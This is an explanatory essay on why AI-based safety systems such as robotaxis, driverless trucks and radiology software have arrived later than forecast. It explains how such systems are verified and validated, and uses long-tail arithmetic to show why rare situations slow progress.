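# Why safe AI-based systems have taken longer to build than expected, and whether the methods for verifying them suffice

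## What is an AI-based safety system, and what does it mean to verify one?

An AI-based safety system uses a trained model to perform or safeguard a function whose failure can injure people. The model is software that learned its task from examples rather than from hand-written rules. Engineers have put such models into cars and hospitals and are trying to put them into aircraft. Most of these systems have arrived later than first forecast or have not arrived at all, and engineers still disagree about how to show that one is safe enough.

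The most familiar example is automatic emergency braking. A camera behind the windscreen, often paired with a radar, monitors the road. A trained model detects pedestrians in the images, and ordinary software calculates whether the car is about to hit one and brakes if the driver has not. Such a system can hurt people by missing a pedestrian or by braking hard for a shadow when another car is close behind.

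A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver. Trained models find other road users, predict where they are going and often help choose the car's path. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a survey of the field by the bodies that advise the US government on science, describes a typical design whose perception stage alone has eight separate vision components.

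Software that scores mammograms, the X-ray images doctors use to screen for breast cancer, for signs of a tumour can also make errors, but these cause harm more slowly. A tumour it misses goes on growing, and a false alarm can send a healthy woman for a biopsy.

### Who or what stands behind the model

In engineering, a "safety function" is anything that brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular dangerous event threatens. An AI model can perform that function itself, or it can do another job while something else keeps people safe. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from two international standards bodies, treats these as separate problems.

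In emergency braking, the model performs the safety function and a driver is still there if it fails, whereas a robotaxi has no driver. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), guidance written for cars, accordingly distinguishes AI that is the vehicle function itself from AI that acts as a safety mechanism. Mammogram software can play either role, depending on how a hospital uses it. A radiologist may also read every scan and be able to catch the model's mistakes, or the hospital may let the same model clear healthy-looking scans without human review.

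Ship fuelling provides an example of a guarded model. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents two models for use when hydrogen starts to leak. One estimates the leak rate from early sensor readings, and the other forecasts how the gas will spread, so that operators can act early. Neither controls the emergency shutdown. Whatever the models forecast, a conventional controller closes the valves once the hydrogen is concentrated enough to burn, at about 4% in air. ISO/IEC grade the uses of AI on a scale from A1, where AI makes automatic decisions inside a safety system, to D, where it is separate enough that it cannot affect the safety function. Flehmig and colleagues place their system at D. A bad forecast can still cause a needless intervention or a missed early warning.

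The models and the shutdown are not fully separate, because they read the same gas sensors and a faulty sensor could give both wrong readings. The shutdown can also be simple because it only has to detect one number crossing a threshold. No sensor gives a comparable reading for a pedestrian, and Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional controller may not cope reliably with images.

### How a trained model differs from written software

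The hydrogen shutdown follows a one-line rule: if the concentration reaches the limit, close the valves. An engineer can read the rule, argue about the limit, and test the controller just above and below it.

Nobody has managed to write such a line for "there is a pedestrian ahead", because people vary too much in shape, clothing and posture, and are often partly hidden by parked vans. So engineers collect examples instead. In supervised learning, the usual method for this kind of task, people label each image in a large set with the right answer, such as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". The model is normally a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on adjustable numbers, often millions of them. A training program feeds in an image, compares the network's answer with the human label, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many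 times over the whole set. When the errors are rare enough, the engineers freeze the numbers and install the network in the car.

They therefore install a very long list of numbers. No single number stands for "leg", and no line of code shows why the network mistook a statue for a person.

This upsets a basic assumption of safety engineering, which is that a system has a specification (a written statement of what it must do, precise enough to check against). For a learned component, the National Academies write, the specification "is a set of training examples". That set is always incomplete, since nobody can photograph every pedestrian in every light. Safety in the cases it leaves out depends on generalisation, meaning how well the model performs on inputs it was not trained on. Engineers estimate this by testing the finished network on labelled images held back from training, which works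 to the extent that those images resemble what the car will encounter.

A model can also learn things from its examples that nobody intended. The National Academies describe a model for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A reviewer would catch that mistake in a written rule, but in a trained network it can go unnoticed until someone tests the model on a bear without snow. Training also favours common cases, because it usually reduces the average error, and a small improvement on very common scenes lowers that average more than a large improvement on a very rare one.

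Such a system can fail even when nothing breaks. Engineers have long experience with malfunctions, such as a snapped camera cable. But if the camera, the computer and the network all run exactly as built and the car still drives at a person in an unusual costume, ISO would class the cause as a "functional insufficiency", meaning that the design was not good enough for the situation.

### How conventional safety engineering works

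The conventional method starts with a list of hazards, the things that could cause harm. For each one, engineers estimate how often the harm would occur and how bad it would be, which together make up the risk. No machine is free of risk, so ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk "which is not tolerable". Somebody has to decide what is tolerable, and the answer depends on the setting. The National Academies point out that the same aircraft can have different tolerable risks in commercial and military use. Regulators or builders often state the decision as a failure-rate target, which is the highest rate of dangerous failures they will accept per hour, mile or use.

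Engineers then write requirements that would meet the target, build the system and check it. They usually draw this sequence as a V. The left arm shows the requirements, from the whole system at the top to its smallest parts at the bottom. For emergency braking, the top requirement might be that the car must stop for a pedestrian who steps out at a stated distance and speed. Lower down, the camera unit must report a person within a set number of milliseconds, and the brakes must then reach full force within a set time. Engineers build the system at the bottom of the V, then work up the right arm, testing each level against the requirements at the same height. They test the camera unit alone, then the assembled braking system, then the car on a track. The V-model exists largely to expose mistakes early, because a wrong requirement costs far more to fix once the car exists.

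Early in development, engineers write down the operational design domain, which is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system must work. The National Academies give the example of a system for use only on freeways, in daytime and good weather. Such a system must detect when it has left its domain. If it uses another trained model to recognise fog, that model will also make mistakes.

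Checking was easier when safety equipment was all hardware. Hardware fails at random as parts wear out, so engineers can measure the failure rate and fit a spare. A software mistake is what ISO/IEC call a systematic failure, one with a definite cause that people can remove only by changing the design or how they make or operate the system. A second copy of the same program contains the same mistake. Engineers can find such mistakes in a simple device by testing everything it can do, but they cannot test a complex one this way. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible or impractical, and allows builders to rely on disciplined development instead, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm.

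Assurance is the broad term for the evidence and reasoning that justify confidence in a safety claim. Some companies present it as a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Most established rules for producing assurance predate learned components, and ISO/IEC noted in 2024 that some standards forbid AI.

### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation has the best-known failure-rate targets. The FAA classifies failures by their consequences and assigns a target probability to each class. The last column below converts that probability into the average time a single aircraft would fly continuously before one such failure.

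| Class of failure | Typical consequence | Accepted probability per flight hour, at most on the order of | One failure per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | 10⁻³ | 42 days |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 years |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 114,000 years |

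A fleet of a thousand airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulates three million flight hours annually. If one particular type of catastrophic failure occurred at exactly the permitted rate, the fleet would experience it about once in 330 years, far longer than any of the aircraft would stay in service.

The number has a surprisingly rough origin, which the FAA sets out in an appendix. In the 1960s the British authority certifying Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Checking every hazard against a shared total was impractical, so the authority assumed there were at most a hundred ways for the systems to cause a catastrophe and gave each an equal share:

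10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The FAA insists that the figure is not a goal for the accident rate, and that meeting it on paper is not enough. Under a separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure. These conditions matter because if a hundred failure types were all exactly at the limit, the imaginary fleet above would suffer a catastrophe about every three years. Real aviation is far safer. The National Academies cite a fatality risk for commercial jets in 2022 equivalent to one person flying every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

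US roads had an estimated 36,640 deaths in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, according to *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a newer rate of 1.02, but it covers only January to June 2026, and the rate tends to be lower in the first half of the year. In the quarterly table in NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, for example, the rate rose from 0.99 in the first quarter of 2014 to 1.17 in the last, and from 1.03 to 1.21 in 2015.

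A rate of 1.10 means one death per 91 million miles, a distance that would take someone who drives 12,000 miles a year about 7,600 years. Assuming an average speed of 30 miles per hour, the road rate is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per vehicle hour, about 330 times the aviation target.

That ratio makes the gap look bigger than it is. The road figure includes deaths from every cause, including drunk driving, while 10⁻⁹ is the allowance for only one of an assumed hundred types of failure. The allowance for all hundred together, 10⁻⁷, is about a third of the road rate. But one catastrophic failure in an airliner can kill everyone aboard, while the road figure counts individual deaths. So "as safe as a human driver" and "as safe as an aircraft system" are very different standards, and both are far too strict for an engineer to confirm with a short track test.

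### Passing verification and failing validation

Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that the requirements, and the system built to them, are right for the real world. The National Academies describe verification as asking whether the builders built the system correctly, and validation as asking whether they built the right system.

Mammogram software shows how a system can pass one and fail the other. Suppose a university hospital requires a model to find at least 90% of the cancers in a set of test scans. The figures here are invented, but the mechanism is real. The model finds 92% of cancers in the kind of patient who was common in its training data and 70% in a kind who was rare. At the university hospital, 95% of the cancers are in the common group, so the overall score is

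0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 70% ≈ 91%.

The model meets its requirement and passes verification. Then a rural hospital buys it, and there the two groups are equal in size:

0.5 × 92% + 0.5 × 70% = 81%.

The failure came from a requirement that described the wrong patients, not from a coding error or a change in the model. According to the National Academies, this happens frequently when a hospital adopts an imaging model trained at a university hospital but has a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people in rural areas.

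More testing at the first hospital would not have helped, because ten times as many scans from the same patients would only have confirmed the 91% more precisely. With hand-written software, a reviewer could at least read the requirement and ask who it left out. Here the training scans are most of the specification, and test scans from the same place have the same gaps. The National Academies therefore want a separate team to decide what test data to collect and to gather it independently. That would probably catch the problem at the rural hospital, but it cannot catch everything. Engineers testing whether a model detects unfamiliar objects have to assume that the ones they thought of resemble the ones still to come, and the National Academies concede that nobody can check this assumption before the system is in use.

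## What was forecast, and how late are these systems?

In September 2012 the governor of California signed a law to open the state's roads to driverless cars. Google had about a dozen test cars at the time, which by its own count had driven themselves more than 300,000 miles without an accident, and its co-founder Sergey Brin spoke at the signing. He predicted, according to MPR News' *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill* (2012), that driverless cars would be commercially available within a decade. Garnier (2012), who covered the event for a San Francisco news site, recorded a bolder version: "You can count on one hand the number of years" before people could experience one. A reporter asked who would get the ticket if such a car ran a red light. "Self-driving cars do not run red lights," Brin replied. In 2016 Uber's test cars missed at least six of them in San Francisco, according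 to Chopra (2017), in *What’s Taking So Long for Driverless Cars to Go Mainstream?*

Later forecasts were bolder than Brin's. In Scientific American's *‘Self-Driving’ Cars Begin to Emerge from a Cloud of Hype*, the transport engineer Steven Shladover places the peak of optimism around 2016, when nearly every large carmaker and technology company was forecasting widespread driverless cars by 2020. The table compares some of the best-known dated forecasts with what happened. Waymo began as Google's driverless-car project and is now a separate company under Google's parent, Alphabet.

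| Who | When | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | 2012 | People can experience a driverless car | 2017 | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Sergey Brin, Google | 2012 | Driverless cars are commercially available | 2022 | Paid rides in some cities; no car on sale that drives itself anywhere |
| Ford | August 2016 | Mass-produced cars without steering wheels, for ride-hailing | 2021 | Never launched; Argo AI, the developer Ford backed, closed in 2022 |
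| Elon Musk, Tesla | October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2016 | AI reads scans better than radiologists | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Many products in use; hospitals still train and hire radiologists |
| Cruise, owned by General Motors (GM) | November 2017 | Robotaxis in dense cities | 2019 | Paid driverless rides in San Francisco from 2022; GM suspended the service in 2023 and closed it in 2024 |
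| Waymo | March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguar cars, enough for a million trips a day | About 2022 | 1,500 Jaguars by May 2025; about 51,000 rides a day in California in September 2026 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | April 2019 | A million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | A service of about 30 cars in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each |
| Aurora | 2021 | Driverless freight trucks | 2023 | First driverless freight runs in Texas in 2025 |

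Tesla's forecasts could fill several more rows of the table. *Still Waiting for Self-Driving Cars*, an article in the magazine Communications of the ACM, reports that Musk forecast full autonomy for the end of 2021 after making similar predictions in 2017, 2019 and 2020. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) recounts how a 2025 plan for 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year shrank within weeks to doubling the original 30. Musk also wanted the robotaxi service in six more cities by the end of 2025. It reached none of them in time, but reached one, Houston, in 2026. By late October, its service area there covered about 250 square miles, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

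### Trucks and radiologists

Many specialists expected driverless trucks to come before driverless taxis. Interstate highways have a common design standard, barriers between opposing traffic, and few pedestrians. Peter Hancock, a psychologist who studies driving, told Communications of the ACM that a shortage of truck drivers would add to the push for driverless trucks. Aurora, an American developer, planned to launch trucks in 2023 and a ride-hailing business in 2024.

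Aurora's trucks began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025. Within weeks, the company put a person back in the driver's seat as an observer at the request of the truck's manufacturer. It added a second Texas route, from Fort Worth to El Paso, later that year. Two other developers, Torc and Plus, chose 2027 for their launches. Trucks are about two years late if Aurora's first run counts, and later still if "driverless" means an empty cab. Robotaxis reached large-scale public service before trucks did, even though they have to deal with cyclists and double-parked vans.

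In radiology, by contrast, the software arrived but has not had the predicted effect on the profession. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten years. Ten years have now passed. Radiology accounts for roughly three quarters of the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised, yet American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025.

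Hinton had combined a forecast about a task with a forecast about a job. Most of the authorised products do something narrow, such as flagging a possible bleed in the brain so that a radiologist looks at that scan sooner. A radiologist also decides which scan a patient needs, compares it with older ones, talks to surgeons and is responsible for the result. In 2025 Hinton said that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction. That is a fair assessment of his remark as a claim about image analysis, but the remark was bad advice to medical students in 2016.

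### Late by which definition?

Whether and when Brin's ten-year forecast came true depends on what counts as a commercially available driverless car. If paid rides in one suburb are enough, Waymo met the forecast in 2020, two years early. If the service must cover many cities, say ten or more, Waymo met it in 2026, four years late. If a family must be able to buy the car and send it anywhere, the forecast has not yet been met.

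The last reading is probably closest to what people had in mind. Brin talked about giving transport to blind, disabled and elderly people, and said Google would work with carmakers rather than build cars itself. Brooks recalls that "self driving" originally suggested a privately owned car and only later came to mean a taxi service.

Engineers use a six-step scale that distinguishes some of these meanings. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a driver watches the road. At level 4, it needs no driver within its operational design domain, which limits where and in what weather it can operate. Level 5 has no such limits. Waymo's service is usually classed as level 4, and Brooks found no company claiming level 5. Systems that leave the driver in charge have spread much more widely. When Communications of the ACM described the market in the early 2020s, most new cars already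 had driver aids such as automatic braking.

Published counts of the cities Waymo serves differ. Waymo was in five at the start of 2026. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) put the number at 14 in early September. In mid-November, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gave 13 operating areas, while *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) gave 15 metropolitan areas. Some of the difference may come from how reporters count cities that are only partly open. In San Diego and Tampa, for example, Waymo admitted riders gradually from a waiting list in September, then announced on 14 October that anyone there could hail a car (*From the road*, 2026).

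Rides are a better measure of scale. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, a state record, according to regulators' data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That is about 51,000 a day, or 357,000 a week, and 50% more than a year earlier.

A rough national figure follows from the fleet. One estimate that Brooks quotes placed 1,300 of Waymo's 1,836 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles in August 2025, or 71%. If California still has about that share of the rides, the national total is

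357,000 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 500,000 rides a week,

or about 72,000 a day. That makes Waymo a real transport service, with about 7% of the million daily trips it talked about in 2018. At 50% growth a year it would need another six or seven years to reach the million, though new cities could shorten that.

The cars' operating area has also shrunk recently. Until November 2026, Waymo ran on freeways in five of its areas. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it on 11 November. Potter reports that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every state, for the second time that year, and that the department has set no date for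 their return. Rides on ordinary streets continue. Freeways were expected to be easy for these cars, and mostly they are, but closed lanes with workers in them present different conditions from open lanes.

Snow is another obstacle to driving "anywhere". Brooks pointed out in January that Waymo had made no promises about cities with heavy snow. Waymo has since begun admitting riders in Denver, where this winter will test how well its service handles snow.

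### How driverless is driverless?

Brooks, a roboticist who spent decades at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and has founded a robot company, doubts that even Waymo's city service delivers what level 4 promised. His objection is that the cars can ask staff in a control centre for advice when they get stuck. The staff do not steer, but they look at the camera images and tell the car, for example, which way to go around an obstacle. Brooks says the cars are believed to get such help every few miles.

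California's figures suggest that remote help is much rarer than "every few miles". Hubbard counts 161,824 stops in which remote staff helped a Waymo car during the third quarter of 2026, over 33.3 million miles of driving, or one per 206 miles and about four per hundred rides. The count covers stops, so it may leave out questions that staff answer while the car keeps moving. But for staff to help every few miles, such questions would have to be dozens of times more common than the stops.

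Cars that rarely need help on average can still depend heavily on remote staff. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer. Cars waited in the road and blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service.

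Remote help also costs money, which matters if the promise was a business that could replace taxis. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division containing Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. The division includes other ventures, so the loss is not all Waymo's. But 47.9% of Waymo's California miles that quarter had no rider aboard, according to Hubbard, and the cars needed remote help as often per mile as in the previous quarter, when a smaller share of the miles were empty.

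### Whose expectations were wrong?

The most prominent forecasts for driverless cars came from companies that needed investors, customers or recruits. Brooks keeps a list of twenty dated forecasts that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and by his reckoning none of those had come true, even late. He collected the forecasts to illustrate hype, so they are not a fair sample of what people predicted at the time.

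Brooks made his own forecasts on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year.

| Brooks's 2018 forecast for the United States | No earlier than | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major city, with marked stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | San Francisco had driverless taxis by 2023; Brooks does not count them, because people could intervene |
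| Such taxis over a wider area in ten major cities, using cars that people drive at other times | 2025 | Waymo passed ten cities in 2026, with a dedicated taxi fleet |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Waymo is in 13 to 15 areas |
| Driverless taxis in one major city that stop wherever the rider likes | 2032 | San Francisco had something close to this by the end of 2024 |
| Driverless taxis on every street in Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | 2035 | Not yet due |

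These predictions look far better than the executives' forecasts, partly because of how they are framed. A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" can be wrong only if the event happens before then. Someone who wrote "no earlier than 2100" beside every entry would have a perfect record so far without telling readers anything useful. Only one of his driving predictions, that a major city will have reserved a substantial area for driverless cars by 2031, also has a deadline.

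Events have really tested only the 2032 entry, and Brooks was probably wrong about it. He concedes that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" what he described, eight years early. He declines to score the forecast as a plain miss because the service uses remote staff and the cars often stop somewhere other than where he wants. His objection about stopping places is fair, since his forecast specified arbitrary ones, but his objection about remote staff is weaker now that California's data show how seldom a car stops for help.

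He also underestimated Waymo's growth in 2026. In January he expected it to go from five cities to ten during the year, and thought it would then have to quintuple that number in 2027 to beat his forecast of 50. Waymo has already nearly tripled its five cities, so it now needs about three and a half times as many by the end of 2027. That still looks unlikely, particularly with the freeways closed to it.

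Shladover's record is similarly mixed. Writing in Scientific American after the 2020 deadlines had passed, he expected the 2020s to bring limited trucking on quiet rural highways, some local parcel delivery and perhaps a little ride-hailing. He was right that the cars would need mapped areas, good conditions and remote human support. But he thought dense cities were the hardest place to start, and most of the rides now happen there.

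Not every investor in the industry was optimistic. Chopra, a venture capitalist, wrote in 2017 that full autonomy was at least a decade off. He expected laws, insurance and public opinion to cause the delay, and thought the technology would soon stop being the main obstacle. His date has held up better than his explanation. On California's freeways, at least, the regulator objects to the technology, because the cars keep driving into roadworks.

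Forecasts of slow deployment were therefore available by 2018. Shladover notes that by then the heads of Waymo, GM, Ford and Aurora had begun to talk of a gradual start in restricted places, although Waymo also forecast a million daily trips that year. It is harder to say how many engineers privately expected a long wait, because cautious engineers inside the companies had little reason to publish a date that contradicted their employer's. People still quote Brooks because he turned out to be mostly right, so the attention he gets doesn't show how common his view was.

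## Why did working demonstrations say so little about the time remaining?

Around 2014, Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, rode around Palo Alto in one of Google's self-driving cars. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that the drive was perfect and that he had thought the finished product was very close. The public got its first driverless rides six years after that ride, in a few suburbs of Phoenix. Karpathy also points out that demonstrations had begun long before his ride. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that drove itself on roads in 1986.

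His ride was good evidence that the car could handle an ordinary day in Palo Alto. But a demonstration lasts perhaps an hour, and in that time a car mostly encounters common things, such as lane markings, traffic lights and other drivers behaving normally. Its safety depends on how it handles what engineers call the long tail, situations that each turn up once in hundreds of thousands of miles. Each is rare, but there are so many that together they are common enough to matter.

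### The arithmetic of the tail

A simple model shows why the tail of rare surprises takes so long to work through. It assumes that the i-th most common kind of surprise occurs at a rate of c/i^a per mile, where c is the rate of the most common kind and a (which must be above 1) sets how quickly the rates fall.

After T miles, the cars have probably met every kind that turns up more than about once in T miles. Those are the kinds numbered up to roughly

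n = (cT)^(1/a).

The rarer kinds are still to come. Their rates add up to approximately

c × n^(1−a) ÷ (a−1),

and substituting for n makes this total fall in proportion to T^−(1−1/a). With a = 2, the rate of unmet surprises falls with the square root of the distance, so a tenfold cut takes a hundred times as much driving. With a = 1.5 it takes a thousand times as much.

The rate of surprises not yet encountered falls much faster with a thin tail. If each kind is half as common as the one before, the rate falls in proportion to 1/T, so ten times the driving cuts it tenfold. The table compares this thin tail with a heavy one in which a = 2. In both, the most common kind occurs once per 1,000 miles, and engineers permanently fix each kind the first time they see it.

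| Miles driven so far | Average distance to the next new kind of surprise, thin tail | The same, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 690,000 miles | 36,000 miles |
| 10 million | 6.9 million miles | 110,000 miles |
| 100 million | 69 million miles | 360,000 miles |
| 1 billion | 690 million miles | 1.1 million miles |

The heavy-tail fleet would have to drive about 3.8 trillion miles, a little more than all American traffic covers in a year, to reach the thin tail's 69 million miles.

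Observers cannot tell these two futures apart by watching a demonstration. Before engineers have fixed anything, a car would get through a 20-mile demonstration without a surprise 96% of the time if the tail is thin and 97% of the time if it is heavy.

It is generous to assume that each kind of problem is fixed the first time it appears. *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), by two leaders of the driving-technology company Mobileye, analyses a small neural network that learns from examples one at a time. Common scenes often have several correct answers, such as merging now or waiting, but a recording contains only the one the driver chose. The network therefore keeps making small, random adjustments on scenes it has already mastered, and these outweigh what it learned from a rare one. By their calculation, a situation ten times rarer needs a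 hundred times as many training examples. With a = 2, cutting the remaining errors tenfold would then take ten thousand times as much data instead of a hundred. The network is a toy model, and Mobileye sells an alternative to simply collecting more data, but the mechanism is plausible and makes the heavy tail worse.

### Is the real tail heavy?

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, used two imaginary worlds to argue for a heavy tail. In a talk to NASA, *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), he supposed that a car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles and that its developer tests it for a billion miles.

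If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles, a test fleet that drives a billion miles meets each kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. If there are instead 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles, the fleet still meets about a thousand surprises, but nearly all are different, and they make up only 1% of the kinds. Fixing all of them improves the car only from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.01 million.

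*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a June 2018 blog post, concluded that a heavy tail of rare events could make any simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing insufficient. A car would also need some way to detect when it had met something unexpected.

Developers can use their own fault records to estimate which of Koopman's worlds they are in. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, takes the share of surprises whose kind has appeared exactly once as the approximate chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind. After a thousand surprises in Koopman's world of 100 kinds, almost every kind has appeared several times, so the estimate is close to zero. In his world of 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the thousand surprises are the only one of their kind, so the estimate is 99%.

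The method works for any shape of tail. If a kind of surprise turns up at rate r per mile, the chance of meeting it exactly once in T miles is rT × e^(−rT). Its expected contribution to the rate of surprises of kinds not yet met is r × e^(−rT), which is that chance divided by T. Summed over all kinds, the expected rate of such surprises therefore equals the expected number of kinds met exactly once, divided by the miles driven.

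The difficulty is deciding what counts as a kind. In a more recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on a stop sign's pole with a road worker holding up a stop sign on a pole. The car should stop and then go in the first case, but in the second it should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. The objects in both scenes are ordinary, and only their combination determines what the car should do. An engineer who files both scenes under "person near stop sign" will get a reassuring estimate, but if the engineer treats every combination as new, every scene is a one-off.

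Nobody seems to have settled how heavy the tail of road surprises is, and Koopman's 2018 slide had a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". There is better evidence about the size of unusual manoeuvres. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the accelerations of human-driven and automated vehicles with what a model predicted from the preceding moments. Deviations of more than five standard deviations, such as violent braking or swerving, were on average about 70,000 times as common as a bell curve implies. A power law, which has a heavy tail, came close to the right frequency. That makes a heavy tail of surprises more believable, but it doesn't show how many kinds of surprise there are.

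### Safer cars produce fewer lessons

In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024), Henry Liu and Shuo Feng argue that dangerous events would be hard to learn from even if there were few kinds, because they are rare and driving involves so many variables. They therefore think the shape of the tail is the wrong thing to worry about.

Liu and Feng's argument concerns training, which estimates each adjustment to the network from a batch of examples. If only one example in a million is dangerous, most batches contain none. The ordinary examples add random variation to the estimate but, on average, nothing useful. Liu and Feng prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the variance of the estimate is at least a million times as large with all the data as with the dangerous examples alone. In general, this minimum factor is 10^r, where r, the rarity, is 3 for one in a thousand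 and 6 for one in a million.

As self-driving cars get safer, engineers learn less from each mile of driving, which is part of what Liu and Feng call the curse of rarity. A fleet with a near miss every 10,000 miles records 100 of them in a million miles. Once the cars are ten times safer, the fleet records only ten in that distance and must drive ten million miles to record 100.

The obvious remedy is to train only on the dangerous events, but developers have to find them first. An earlier version of the paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022), explains that a network needs near misses as well as crashes, because it has to learn what successful avoidance looks like. Laura Major, who runs the robotaxi developer Motional, said in January 2026 that less than 1% of the data its fleet collects is helpful, according to Tech Brew. Motional built a machine-learning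 system to search for that fraction.

Liu and Feng are right that rarity is a problem whatever the tail's shape, but the shape still matters for a forecast because it determines how many separate lessons remain to be learned.

### The march of nines

Karpathy describes the same slow progress from a manager's point of view. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. In his experience each nine takes about as much work as the one before, which he calls a "march of nines". He thinks Tesla got through two or three in his five years there.

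That pace gives a rough timetable for a hypothetical demonstration car that completes 90% of ten-mile trips without a serious mistake. Liu and Feng's earlier paper puts the crash rate of average American drivers at 1.9 per million miles, or one crash in about 53,000 such trips. Going from one failure in ten to one in 53,000 takes 3.7 more nines, or six to nine years at Tesla's pace. Matching the human rate of fatal accidents, roughly one death per 9.1 million trips, takes about six more nines from the same starting point, or 10 to 15 years. Counting from Karpathy's ride, that means between 2024 and 2029. These dates are rough, because most mistakes don't cause crashes and Karpathy was guessing at the number of nines, but they are still much closer to what happened than the forecasts of 2016.

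Assuming equal work for each nine is optimistic, because each one needs ten times as much driving as the last if the tail is thin and a hundred times as much if it is heavy (a = 2). The work per nine can stay constant only if the fleet grows enormously or engineers learn much more from each mile. Google's cars had driven 300,000 miles by 2012, and Waymo's had driven more than 270 million without a driver by June 2026, about 900 times as many. That increase is enough for three more nines with a thin tail but only one and a half with the heavy one.

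Forecasters would probably have been too optimistic even without a long tail. People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979. For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took more than 55. Only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. Even their forecasts for the case where everything went badly averaged 49 days. But these students overran by weeks on a familiar kind of task, so the finding is weak evidence about a decade-long engineering project. The long tail is a further, more specific cause of optimism, because early repairs remove the most common failures and make progress look faster than it will be later.

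### People, sensors and repairs

Some rare situations are hard even when engineers know about them, particularly those that involve predicting people. Ed Olson, who runs the robotaxi developer May Mobility, told Tech Brew that vision software handles odd sights fairly well, such as a pedestrian carrying a disco ball, but he finds human behaviour harder. If a car slightly misjudges where a jaywalker is heading, it may brake unnecessarily or fail to brake at all.

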